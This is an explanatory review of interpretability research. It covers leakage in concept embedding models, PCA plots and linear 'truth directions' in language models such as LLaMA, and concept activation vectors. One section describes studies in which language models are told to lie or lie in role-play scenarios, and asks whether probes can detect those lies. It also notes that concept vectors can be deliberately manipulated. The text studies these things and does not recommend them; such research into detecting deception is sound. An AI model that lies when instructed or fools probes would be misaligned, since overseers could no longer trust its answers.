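Models with a higher task score were also more accurate at the task, while concept accuracy was unrelated to either measure. Parisini and colleagues infer that CEMs rely heavily on leakage for their success. They also cite a result from the 2022 paper, where removing up to 90% of the bird concepts from training barely changed accuracy at naming species. We would expect a large drop if the models relied mainly on the concepts to name species.

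In CBMs, leakage generally falls as the weight α on the concept labels rises, at least until α is so large that training starts to fail. In CEMs, a higher α and more frequent random interventions raised the own-concept score, as intended, but the other-concept score rose similarly. The researchers found no setting that improved the learning of concepts while reducing leakage between them. When they applied the CBM scores to the CEM's probabilities *p*, leakage did fall as supervision increased. A user who inspects only the probabilities would therefore see less leakage, even though the vectors passed to the label predictor contain more information about other concepts.

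Part of this rise may be harmless. Because the other-concept score has no baseline, it goes up whenever an embedding represents its own concept better and that concept is correlated with others. This effect could explain very little of the rise in the version of TabularToy with weakly correlated concepts, because I calculate that two of its concept labels share only about 0.02 bits. It could explain much more in the bird data, where birds with black heads tend to have black backs.

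### Two readings of the subclusters

Both sides agree that the embeddings contain information about the task. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed them to be able to hold it, and their XOR result shows that the models use this capacity. With a linear label predictor, the CEM reached 99% accuracy on XOR, while the CBMs with the same kind of predictor stayed at chance. If each embedding depended only on its own concept, the predictor would add a contribution from each concept and compare the sum with a threshold. No such rule gets more than three of the four combinations right, so the accuracy could not exceed 75%. At least one embedding must therefore contain information about the other concept.

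The disagreement is about whether this makes the embedding a better or worse representation of its concept. The argument for better is that a vector can hold detail that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Gulls and terns, for example, may both have white wings that differ in shade or pattern. Leakage can also be useful. When the researchers deliberately set a few concepts to the wrong value, the CEM lost little accuracy and the CBMs lost more. The researchers suggest that the vector for the wrong state still carries information about the species. Debole and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether models should always avoid leakage, because in some settings it has made them more robust to interventions.

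The same tolerance of errors is a drawback for anyone using the concepts to test the model. Suppose a user switches "white wings" off to see whether the model still classifies the bird as a gull. If the "absent" vector also identifies gulls, the prediction may stay the same even though an ordinary CBM would have relied on white wings. This is why Parisini and colleagues warn that CEMs may be ill-suited to high-risk uses such as medicine.

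A more precise definition of leakage settles part of the dispute. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as whatever the learned concepts reveal about the task once we already know all the true concept labels:

I(*y*; *ĉ* | *t*) = H(*y* | *t*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *t*)

The method estimates leakage by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true labels alone and another from the true labels and the learned concepts together. The estimate is the reduction in prediction error, measured in bits or similar units. In tests, mainly on synthetic data with 30 controlled levels of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell with the true level. Some were negative, although leakage itself cannot be, and the results depended on the type of classifier.

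Results under this definition can differ greatly from the scores of Parisini and colleagues. In XOR and TabularToy, the true concepts determine the answer, so H(*y* | *t*) is zero. The conditional measure is then also zero, even if the embedding of concept 1 is enough to predict the answer. The same is true of the voted bird labels, because a classifier that Parisini and colleagues trained on all 112 of them predicted the species with 100% accuracy. On a version with only 22 concepts, such a classifier reached 84%, so there is some room for leakage in Makonnen and colleagues' sense.

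The right measure depends on how we plan to use the model. The conditional measure tests whether the concepts as a whole carry any information that is not on the list. The per-concept scores test whether the vector named "white wings" is about white wings, which is what a plot of that vector appears to show. By the per-concept standard, Parisini and colleagues have the stronger case on the synthetic datasets, where a yes-or-no concept has no gradations for the extra structure to represent.

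Comparing photographs of different bird species with nearly identical wings could help show whether the subclusters follow the appearance of the wings or the identity of the bird. If the embedding represents wings, these photographs should lie close together, while those of birds of the same species with different-looking wings should lie apart. Photographs with the wings hidden would be even more informative. Saralajew and colleagues came close to this test when they blurred body parts and found that concept scores hardly changed. That result favours the leakage reading, but it concerns only the scores, and the full vectors might have moved more.

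### Alignment leakage

Random interventions can create a further problem that a plot of the mixtures does not show. Parisini and colleagues call the vector for the true state of a concept "aligned", so the aligned vector is *c*⁺ for a white-winged bird and *c*⁻ for any other bird. A correct intervention always selects the aligned vector, so during training a model can learn to benefit from interventions by putting more information about the species into its aligned vectors than into its unaligned ones. The researchers call this alignment leakage.

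The mixture formula suggests how it might arise. The gradient of the task loss reaches *c*⁺ in proportion to *p* and *c*⁻ in proportion to 1 − *p*. When the model is confident and correct, nearly all of the gradient goes to the aligned vector, and during a random intervention all of it does. The layer that computes *c*⁺ is therefore trained mostly to distinguish white-winged species from one another, and very little to distinguish between other species.

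If T stands for the task score of one kind of vector over a given set of inputs, the alignment leakage is

A = T(*c*⁺ aligned) − T(*c*⁺ unaligned) + T(*c*⁻ aligned) − T(*c*⁻ unaligned)

It ranges from −2 to 2. A positive value means that aligned vectors predict the task better, and zero means no alignment leakage. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Inputs | T for *c*⁺ | T for *c*⁻ |
|---|---|---|
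| White-winged birds | 0.70 (aligned) | 0.50 (unaligned) |
| Other birds | 0.65 (unaligned) | 0.80 (aligned) |

The result is 0.70 − 0.65 + 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.35. The formula needs all four terms because *c*⁺ is aligned for one set of birds and unaligned for the other, and species may simply be easier to tell apart in one of the sets. Grouping the terms by set avoids this problem, because each difference then compares two vectors for the same photographs. The aligned vector scores 0.20 higher among white-winged birds and 0.15 higher among the others, which again adds up to 0.35. Comparing only the two scores for *c*⁺ would give a difference of 0.05 and miss most of the effect.

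Parisini and colleagues found alignment leakage in CEMs trained on TabularToy and on the bird data, and it was stronger with a high α and frequent random interventions. They did not find it on 3dshapes, dSprites (images of simple flat shapes) or HAM10K (photographs of skin lesions), and they do not establish why the datasets differ. Alignment leakage is therefore not a general property of CEMs, and each model needs to be tested for it.

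A plot of the mixtures would probably not reveal it. This is an inference from the formula, and the researchers did not test it. A confident prediction puts the plotted point almost exactly at *c*⁺ or *c*⁻, and if the prediction is also correct, that vector is the aligned one. In the earlier example, the second coordinate of *c*⁻ was 0.2 for the gull and −0.2 for the tern, so the "absent" vectors also contained information about species. At *p* = 0.99, the second coordinate of the gull's mixture is 0.596. Erasing that information by setting the second coordinate of *c*⁻ to zero changes the mixture's coordinate to 0.594, a difference too small to see in a plot.

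Wrong or uncertain predictions would make the unaligned vectors visible, but CEMs get about 96% of the bird concept labels right, so there are few such points. The obvious remedy is to plot *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ separately and check how well each separates the species for the same photographs.

Alignment leakage also makes successful corrections harder to interpret. Suppose the model gives a white-winged gull a low *p* and a person corrects it. The species prediction may improve because the label predictor now has the right information about the wings, or because the correction replaces a vector that carries little information about the species with one that carries a lot. Parisini and colleagues think this kind of mechanism may help explain why CEMs respond well to corrections if they were trained with random interventions, but only mildly if they were not. They also report that CEMs with severe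 leakage can lose no accuracy when every concept is set to its true value. Passing this test is therefore very weak evidence that a CEM has no leakage, although a large loss of accuracy proves leakage in a CBM.

### Embeddings trained to be more uniform

Cai and colleagues, who showed how far CEM embeddings shift when only the background changes, propose a remedy called the reliability-enhanced CEM (RECEM), which adds two things to the CEM. The first, concept mixup, moves the "present" vector of each image that has a concept part of the way towards the average for all such images. During training, the label predictor predicts the species from these blended vectors, which discourages it from relying on what is peculiar to each image. The second is a separate vector for features that are irrelevant to the concepts. Training penalises this vector if it helps to predict the species, and requires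 that it and the concept embeddings together are enough to reconstruct *h*.

RECEM correctly classified 79.8% of birds in the original images and 64.1% in images with random backgrounds, about 1 and 4 percentage points more than the CEM. The additions help, but RECEM's accuracy still falls by almost 16 percentage points when the background changes, so its embeddings still depend heavily on the background.

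To check for leakage, Cai and colleagues used the CAS and the oracle impurity score (OIS). The OIS trains a small network for every pair of concepts to predict the label of one from the learned representation of the other. It then compares the results with how well the true labels predict each other. A lower OIS means less leakage, whereas a higher CAS means better alignment:

| Model | CAS, birds | OIS, birds | CAS, faces | OIS, faces |
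|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 86.1 | 43.5 | 79.5 | 41.0 |
| RECEM | 93.2 | 56.5 | 84.4 | 28.0 |

On the faces, RECEM is better by both scores. On the birds, its embeddings match their own concept labels better but also contain more information about other concepts. The two scores can disagree because the CAS does not penalise extra information. An embedding that groups birds by species has a high CAS on the voted labels and also predicts every other concept.

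Cai and colleagues blame the OIS, which they say assumes that concepts are independent, while many bird concepts are correlated. That explanation is not fully convincing, since the score already subtracts how well the true labels predict each other. Parisini and colleagues found other reasons to distrust the OIS. It was well above zero for hard CBMs, which have no leakage by construction, and it varied widely when they recomputed it for the same model. But a bias that affects all models does not explain why RECEM scores worse than the CEM on one dataset and better on the other.

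Another possible explanation is RECEM's training, which removes information about the species from the separate vector but still requires the reconstruction of *h*. As Cai and colleagues describe, this pushes the information into the concept embeddings. On the voted labels, more information about the species means more information about every other concept. However, the concepts also define the classes in their face data, so the same training should have raised the OIS there, but the OIS fell. Neither account fits both datasets. Computing Parisini and colleagues' task score for both models would at least show whether RECEM's embeddings contain more information about the species.

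*V-CEM* (2025) makes the embeddings even more uniform. It treats each concept embedding as a draw from one of two normal distributions, centred on μ⁺ for "present" and μ⁻ for "absent". Training pulls the embeddings for each state into a dense cluster around its centre. When a person corrects a concept, the model inserts the centre for the corrected state. Since μ⁺ is the same vector for every photograph, inserting it adds no information about the species beyond the concept's state, which removes the usual route for alignment leakage.

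One could test an ordinary CEM with a similar replacement, swapping each embedding for the average embedding for its predicted state and then retraining the label predictor on these averages. All birds with *p* above 0.5 for "white wings", for example, would receive the same vector. The drop in accuracy would measure how much the model gained from variation within the two main clusters, including the subclusters by species.

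## Plots of true and false statements in language models

When a language model's activations for true and false statements form separate groups, the separation may reflect whether the statements are true. But it could also arise because true statements tend to be more predictable than false ones and to combine related words.

### The statements and the split

Marks and Tegmark wrote their statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false), and kept to facts that the models very likely know. They also negated statements with "not" and joined pairs with "and" or "or". So that the country named would not reveal whether a statement was true, they chose countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones. They ran further tests on three less tidy datasets from other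 researchers, including CommonClaim, a set of claims that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled.

They used an experiment to decide which activation to plot. They gave the model a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. Then they replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from the same prompt about Toronto, and checked whether the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Replacements affected the answer in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The plots use the activation at the full stop that ends the statement.

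In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, true and false statements separate in the top two components of the tidy datasets. In the 7-billion-parameter version, number comparisons cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty". The separation appears rapidly in the early-middle layers, and somewhat later for statements with "and" or "or".

When Marks and Tegmark read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so statements ending in "China" sat together. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured the effect in small models with pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Without the full stop, the fitted axis separated true from false statements slightly better than chance at the embedding layer (an average AUC of 0.534 over six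 models). The model has not computed anything at that layer, so some of the separation has to come from the identity of the last word.

### From the split to a representation of truth

To get from such a plot to the claim that the model represents truth, we need four premises:

1. True and false statements separate along an axis that PCA found without the labels.
2. No other difference between the two groups explains the separation.
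3. The same axis separates true from false statements on other topics and in other sentence forms.
4. The model relies on position along this axis when it judges whether a statement is true.

The plots by Marks and Tegmark show a separation between true and false statements, but only for the simple statements they used. Establishing the other premises requires testing different statements or intervening on the model.

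### Likelihood and association

A model trained to predict text would clearly benefit from representing how likely a statement is. Truth correlates with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement, at 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the translations. For the negated versions of these datasets, the correlations are negative, at −0.63 and −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the statement false.

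To test whether likelihood was the explanation, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the translations but worse than chance on some of the datasets where true statements are less likely than false ones. Probes trained on number comparisons classified over 95% of the translations correctly in the two larger models. So the activations contain information about truth that likelihood doesn't account for.

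The templates themselves provide a rival explanation that is harder to rule out. "The city of X is in Y" is true exactly when X and Y belong together, so a network that represented only pairings such as Beijing with China would give the same plot. In "x is larger than y", truth coincides with the first number being larger. A plot of one template can't distinguish truth from the simpler fact, however clean the split. Adding the opposite template can, because inserting "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the truth of a statement without changing the simpler fact.

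Marks and Tegmark plotted "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together. In the 13B model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for the two kinds, so the true statements of one kind fall on the same side as the false statements of the other. We would expect this if the visible axis mainly followed which number is larger. In the 70B model, both kinds separate in the same direction. City statements and their negations change similarly across the layers of the 13B model. They separate in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and in the same direction later.

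### Two directions, and why probes fail on negations

A little algebra accounts for all three arrangements. Let *g* be a vector that the activation gains when a statement is true and loses when it is false. Let *r* be a vector for the simpler fact, which goes with truth in affirmative statements and against it in negated ones. Relative to the average of its dataset, each kind of statement then sits at:

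| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | *g* + *r* | −*g* − *r* |
| Negated | *g* − *r* | −*g* + *r* |

Affirmative statements therefore separate along *g* + *r*, and negated ones along *g* − *r*. If *g* and *r* are at right angles, the cosine similarity of these two directions is

(‖*g*‖² − ‖*r*‖²) / (‖*g*‖² + ‖*r*‖²)

When *r* is three times as long as *g*, the cosine is −0.8 and the two splits run in nearly opposite directions. The cosine is 0 when the lengths are equal and 0.8 when *g* is three times as long as *r*. Changing the relative lengths of the two components is enough to turn one arrangement into another. Marks and Tegmark give much the same explanation in words, and suggest that the abstract component has more weight in larger models and later layers.

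Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted this two-vector model to the activations of LLaMA-3-8B by least squares, using statements on six topics and their negations. Along *g*, true statements score above false ones with an AUC of 0.98, whether or not they are negated. Along *r*, the AUC is close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. This explains why earlier researchers' probes worked on affirmative statements but failed on negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds a direction near *g* + *r*. The gap between true and false negated statements along that direction is proportional to ‖*g*‖² − ‖*r*‖², which is zero if the two vectors are equally long and negative if *r* is longer. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in five other models.

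Bürger and colleagues call *r* a "polarity-sensitive truth direction", polarity being whether a statement is affirmative or negated. This name may overstate the connection between *r* and truth. If *r* follows association between words, as Marks and Tegmark's account suggests, it relates to truth only because of how the templates are built. In LLaMA-3-8B, number comparisons separate along *g* but not along *r*. This fits the association reading, since "sixty-one" has no special connection with "seventy-four". Bürger and colleagues instead propose that the model does not treat these comparisons as affirmative or negated.

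Vicidomini found that *r* is longer than *g* in Qwen2.5-1.5B. An axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it nearly always ranked false negated statements above true ones. The general direction *g* still separated them with an AUC of 0.954. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415, which by the formula above makes *r* about 1.6 times as long as *g*, so *r* should dominate a plot of mixed statements. It did when he took the leading direction of the differences between true and false partners, without labelling which pairs were negated. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with *r* and 0.157 with *g*. In LLaMA-3-8B the order is reversed, with the first component close to *g* and the second close to *r*. A plot of only affirmative statements would show a clean split in both models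 and no sign of this difference.

Two more results from Bürger and colleagues limit how far the premise about other topics holds. First, after they removed both *g* and *r* from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements, but it failed on other topics. City statements therefore have some feature of their own that correlates with truth, and it may contribute to a plot of cities alone. Second, their classifier misclassified about 200 city statements, all of them false, although true and false city statements separated perfectly along *g*. The cut-off it had learned from other topics was in the wrong place for cities. Plots centred separately for each dataset don't show this kind of offset.

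### What the 60% figure measures

Bürger and colleagues report that the first principal component explains about 60% of the variance for affirmative statements, and that the first two explain over 60% when negations are included. In the raw activations, the same two components account for only about 10% of the variance, so the higher figures don't measure the share of the model's activity that concerns truth.

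The difference comes from two steps before the PCA. The researchers subtracted each dataset's average, then replaced its true statements with their average activation and its false statements with theirs, so six topics became twelve points. Averaging removes most of the variation unrelated to truth. In the running example, the variance is 4.25 for truth, 9 for length and 6.25 for topic, so truth makes up 22% of the total. Averaging 100 true and 100 false statements shrinks the variances for length and topic to about 0.05 and 0.03, while the gap between the two groups still contributes 4. Truth then accounts for 98% of the variance, although the network and the statements are unchanged.

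The 60% figure also needs a baseline. Each dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, so after centring, its two averages are mirror images, and the twelve points contain only six independent directions. If the topics had nothing in common and all the gaps were equally long, each component would explain one sixth of the variance, or 17%. The observed 60% is well above that, which is good evidence that the gaps for different topics point in roughly the same direction. For a scatter plot of single statements, the 10% figure is the relevant one.

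### An irrelevant word and a stated opinion

The templates in these studies leave little variation for PCA to detect except truth. By contrast, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added another source of variation in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

In their basic set-up, the researchers used each film review twice, once followed by a claim that its sentiment is positive and once by a claim that it is negative, so exactly one claim in each pair is right. They subtracted the average activation for each ending, took the difference within each pair and ran PCA on the differences. Subtracting the averages removes the contrast between the words "positive" and "negative", which all the pairs share. The difference between right and wrong claims remains, because "positive" is the right ending for some reviews and the wrong one for others. In Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind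 model with 70 billion parameters, a threshold at zero on the first component classified the reviews accurately.

Then they added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of both texts in each pair. The first component then separated the pairs by that word, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The plot of the first three components shows two prominent groups, one for each word, and the sentiment of the reviews is less prominent. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other should have cancelled a word that both contain. Presumably it didn't because the last word also changes how the model processes the claim before it. A classifier trained with labels still worked well, so the information about the reviews remained.

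A more realistic version replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. PCA separated the points into two groups by her opinion, each with subgroups by the review's actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the axis may only record whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text, which is a simpler explanation than the model representing what Alice believes. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times and emphatically.

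In one experiment, the plot showed a possible problem that the accuracy figures did not. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she dislikes capitalism. The PCA classifier stayed accurate on companies, but the plot showed four clusters that could be divided either by the correct topic or by whether Alice would lie about it.

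Small changes to a prompt can also affect whether true and false statements separate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, Chinchilla's activations did not cluster by truth under a standard prompt. Clusters became somewhat clearer when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally. The effect was less consistent in other models.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, looks for truth using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It trains a probe to give the two members of a pair probabilities that add up to 1 and are far from 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can meet both demands perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, if each prompt contains either "Banana" or "Shed", the probe can give the text that calls a review positive a probability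 of 1 and the text that calls it negative a probability of 0 when the word is "Banana", and do the reverse when it is "Shed". The probabilities always add up to 1, but they depend only on which word appears and not on the review.

These experiments show that the first axis of a plot separates true from false statements only when the researcher has removed whatever would otherwise vary more. They do not refute the finding that larger LLaMA-2 models represent truth.

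### Whether the model uses the direction

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model relies on the axis by asking it to label translation statements TRUE or FALSE after two solved examples. They added the fitted direction to the activations at the end of each false statement and subtracted it at the end of each true one. They then measured how far the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE moved towards its usual level for the opposite kind of statement.

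Suppose that the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If adding the direction raises the false ones to 0.5, the effect is (0.5 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.79. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. For the difference of means, the results were:

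| Statements used to fit the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

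These effects are large, especially since the data used to fit the city and number directions contained no Spanish words. The logistic regression direction fitted to the cities, which classifies about equally well, had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19 in the 13B model. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probe more accurate on translations but weakened the intervention in the 13B model.

The last row does not fit well with the view that these directions represent truth. In the 13B model, a direction fitted only to the likelihood of nonfactual text made the model treat false statements as true almost as effectively as the city direction did. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but suggest that it may come from their choice of test statements, since truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the translations. If so, the experiment was poorly suited to distinguishing truth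 from likelihood.

Negated translations would be a better test. Adding a truth direction should push the model towards TRUE on these too, whereas adding a likelihood direction should push it towards FALSE if the model has learned that likely-sounding negations are usually false.

Even a successful test would not rule out some alternatives to truth. The curated statements are all simple and uncontroversial, so a direction for "commonly believed" or "easy to verify" would behave the same way as one for truth, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge.

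### Models instructed to lie

So far, the true statements have also been the ones that a model would call true if asked. A model instructed to lie should call them false instead. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label statements "True" or "False" under an honest prompt, a neutral prompt and a dishonest prompt that told the model to answer incorrectly. Llama's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% under the honest prompt to 10% under the dishonest one, so it usually followed the instruction to lie.

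For the city statements, Llama's activations split cleanly by truth under all three prompts. The clusters began to separate at layer 8 and stayed distinct through layer 32, the last layer. Linear probes also predicted the answer each prompt called for. Long and colleagues say this suggests that the model keeps the fact and switches the answer in its later layers, though probes can't prove it.

Another explanation is that the probes detected the model's answer rather than whether the statement was true. They trained separate probes for each prompt and read the activation just before the answer, where Marks and Tegmark found in their replacement experiment that the model encodes its prediction. If the model reverses nearly every answer, a probe for the answer is the same as a probe for truth with its sign flipped, so success under each prompt can't show which of the two the activations encode.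 Separate PCA plots can't show this either, because their left and right are arbitrary.

A better test would be to fit an axis to activations from the honest prompt and project activations from the dishonest prompt onto it. True statements would stay on the same side if the axis tracks truth, and move to the other side if it tracks the answer the model is about to give.

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active. Some features were active under the honest prompt and almost inactive under the dishonest one, or the reverse, and plots of these features separate the two conditions well. But the colours in these plots show which instruction the model was given, not whether the statement is true. The prompts contain different words, such as "honest" and "dishonest", and the features may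 be responding to those words.

Bürger and colleagues have more direct evidence on lies. They put LLaMA-3-8B into role-play scenarios, such as that of an estate agent selling a house with termites, and had it write the replies. They then applied classifiers trained only on simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The classifier built on *g* sorted 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. Since the model had produced the lies itself, *g* can't simply track which statements the model would produce.

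The model lied mostly in scenarios that gave it an incentive to, so a classifier could do well by detecting the incentive rather than the lie. Only six replies were honest despite an incentive. The classifier got 82% of those right on average over repeated training runs. This is encouraging, but six replies is a very small sample.

### Open-domain claims

The split that Long and colleagues found for cities disappeared in less uniform datasets. In plots of CommonClaim and CounterFact, a set of factual statements on many subjects, true and false claims overlapped at every layer. Under the honest prompt, Llama still judged 77% of the CommonClaim statements and 76% of the CounterFact statements correctly, and the probes retained some of their accuracy on both, so the overlap was not due to a lack of knowledge.

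Long and colleagues attribute the overlap to vocabulary and sentence structure, which vary much more in open-domain claims and dominate the top components. Marks and Tegmark's projections support this explanation, because true and false open-domain statements were among those that separated when projected onto the components of their city statements. The two studies used different models and reading positions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that fitting the axes to the open-domain claims themselves hides the split between true and false.

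True and false statements can also overlap in a plot because the model doesn't know the facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main model in Vicidomini's July 2026 study, completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly. In his two- and three-dimensional plots, true and false CounterFact statements formed no visible clusters, and the centres of the two groups were closer together than the typical spread of the points. The fitted axis alone gave an AUC of about 0.79, and a probe on the full activation reached 0.85. When he mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, the axis's AUC fell to 0.64 while the probe's stayed at 0.84; no single direction worked well for both datasets.

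In both the Gemma pair and the Granite pair, the model with more knowledge had the larger distance between axis and probe. These results, from the paper's own table, contradict its conclusion that the distance shrinks as knowledge increases within a model family.

### Correct and faulty programs

A program's correctness is also a matter of fact, but programs vary in far more ways than sentences from a template. In an August 2026 study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether the direction for code correctness is a stable property of a model or depends on how one extracts it. They tried 576 combinations of method, prompt, reading position, data and model, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The test was to pick the one correct program out of four candidates, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

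No combination was best in every case. The difference of means beat PCA overall on both benchmarks, but for most other choices, the better option on one benchmark was the worse one on the other. For example, averaging the activations over the whole program worked better on BigCodeBench, whose tasks call external libraries, while reading only the last token worked better on HumanEval, a set of short self-contained problems.

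The data used for fitting mattered even more. On BigCodeBench, the best combination chose the correct program 71 to 77% of the time when the researchers fitted the direction to other tasks from the same benchmark, but only 16 to 28% of the time when they fitted it to simple tasks that a language model had written.

Correct and faulty programs may differ in style, and the direction may reflect that difference. To test this, the researchers made pairs of programs that differ only in the fault. For example, they changed a plus sign to a minus in a working program and kept the result if it failed its tests. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to such pairs distinguished correct from faulty programs in new pairs of the same kind with high accuracy, but this success did not carry over to choosing among the benchmark's own candidate programs.

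Removing the differences in style therefore did not isolate correctness. Perhaps the direction represented small damaging edits to good programs, which would be of little help in recognizing a program that someone wrote badly from the start. A plot of the edited pairs along this direction would presumably still show two well-separated groups, labelled "correct" and "incorrect".

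## Comparing many concept vectors

In the plots so far, each point was an input or a vector computed for one input. When each point is the fitted vector for a whole concept, it summarizes hundreds or thousands of activations. The point looks the same whether its vector was fitted to 50 examples or 5,000. To judge such a plot, we need to know where the points would fall if the vectors were random, and how far each point would move if we refitted its vector.

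### What random vectors would show

The variance explained by a two-component PCA plot of concept vectors is informative only when compared with the figure for the same number of random vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 16 random vectors are almost equally long and almost at right angles to one another. PCA subtracts their average, which leaves 15 independent directions with nearly the same variance, so the two plotted components explain about 2/15 of the total, or 13%. (In 4,096 dimensions, chance differences between the directions raise this to nearly 15%.) For *n* random vectors the figure is roughly 2/(*n* − 1), which gives 50% for five vectors and 100% for three.

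Some grouping by category is expected by chance. Suppose the 16 concepts come from four categories of four. For any point, 3 of the 15 others belong to its category, so about three of the 16 points would have a nearest neighbour from their own category by chance. A complete separation into the right four groups is far less likely, because there are 2,627,625 ways to divide 16 concepts into four groups of four. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a separation, but anything that the vectors in a category share could, including something about how the researcher built them.

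Two axes are also too few to show four equally distant categories accurately. Their centres form a regular tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions, so any flat plot distorts the distances between them. If the plot projects along one edge, the two centres at its ends land on the same point. Those two categories can then overlap in the plot even though they are as far apart as any other pair in the full space.

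### Sixteen concepts in three language models

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made a plot of this kind in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*. They chose four sports events, four kinds of populated place, four animals and four film genres, and had GPT-4o write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts for each concept. They recorded each text's last-token activation in the second-to-last layer of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of LLaMA-2 and of Google's Gemma-7B.

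They wanted to replace the single vector for a concept with a distribution. For each concept, they drew 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts at random, fitted a logistic regression probe, and repeated this 1,000 times. They used the mean and variance of the 1,000 fitted vectors in each dimension to define a normal distribution, treating the dimensions as independent, and called it the Gaussian concept subspace. They then sampled 1,000 new vectors from this distribution, within one standard deviation of the mean. The PCA plot shows one point per concept, which is the average of its sampled vectors.

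In all three models, concepts from the same category tended to cluster, most clearly the sports and the film genres. The researchers also compared cosine similarities in the full space, where no projection can distort them, and again found higher values within categories than between them. This supports the clustering seen in the plots. The cosines give less support to another observation, that places and animals lie closer together than other categories do. The plots show this for all three models, but the researchers note it in the cosines only for the two LLaMA models. For Gemma, the closeness may come from flattening the tetrahedron.

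The size of each concept's cloud is a different matter, because the researchers' sampling rule largely determines it. Fitted vectors for the same concept had cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9 with one another. Sampled vectors had similarities above 0.93, which Zhao and colleagues count as greater consistency. Let μ be the average vector and *s*² the total variance around it. Two independent draws then have a cosine similarity of about

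‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + *s*²)

A similarity of 0.85 implies that *s*² = 0.18‖μ‖². If "within one standard deviation" means cutting off each dimension at that distance, the remaining values have only 29% of a normal distribution's variance. The same formula then gives a similarity of 0.95 for the sampled vectors, or 0.93 if the fitted vectors have a similarity of 0.80. These values match the reported ones, so the extra consistency comes from discarding the tails and would appear with any data. A stricter cut would have made the concepts look even more consistent. The cut hardly affects the positions in the plot, because the average of 1,000 draws symmetric around μ is close to μ wherever the tails are cut.

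The way the researchers tested accuracy also favours the sampled vectors. They tested each fitted vector on the 8,000 texts outside its own sample, but tested the sampled vectors on all 10,000, reasoning that these had not been trained on the data. However, the mean and variance used to generate the sampled vectors came from 1,000 probes that, together, had been trained on practically every text. The sampled vectors were as accurate as the fitted ones or slightly more so, which may be partly because they were tested on texts used to train the probes.

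### The negative examples are part of the vector

A name like "football match" refers only to the positive examples, but the negatives count just as much. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, work this out for the difference of means. Let μ₂ and Σ₂ be the mean and covariance of the activations for the concept, μ₁ and Σ₁ those for the non-concept inputs, and *n*₂ and *n*₁ the numbers of examples. The fitted vector *w* then has

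mean of *w* = μ₂ − μ₁

covariance of *w* = Σ₁/*n*₁ + Σ₂/*n*₂

More data shrink the covariance but don't change the mean. Using a different kind of negative example changes μ₁, and therefore the direction the vector settles on, however many examples there are. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of non-concept inputs rather arbitrary and say that earlier work largely overlooked it. They also show that someone can deliberately manipulate a CAV to raise or lower the TCAV scores of chosen classes.

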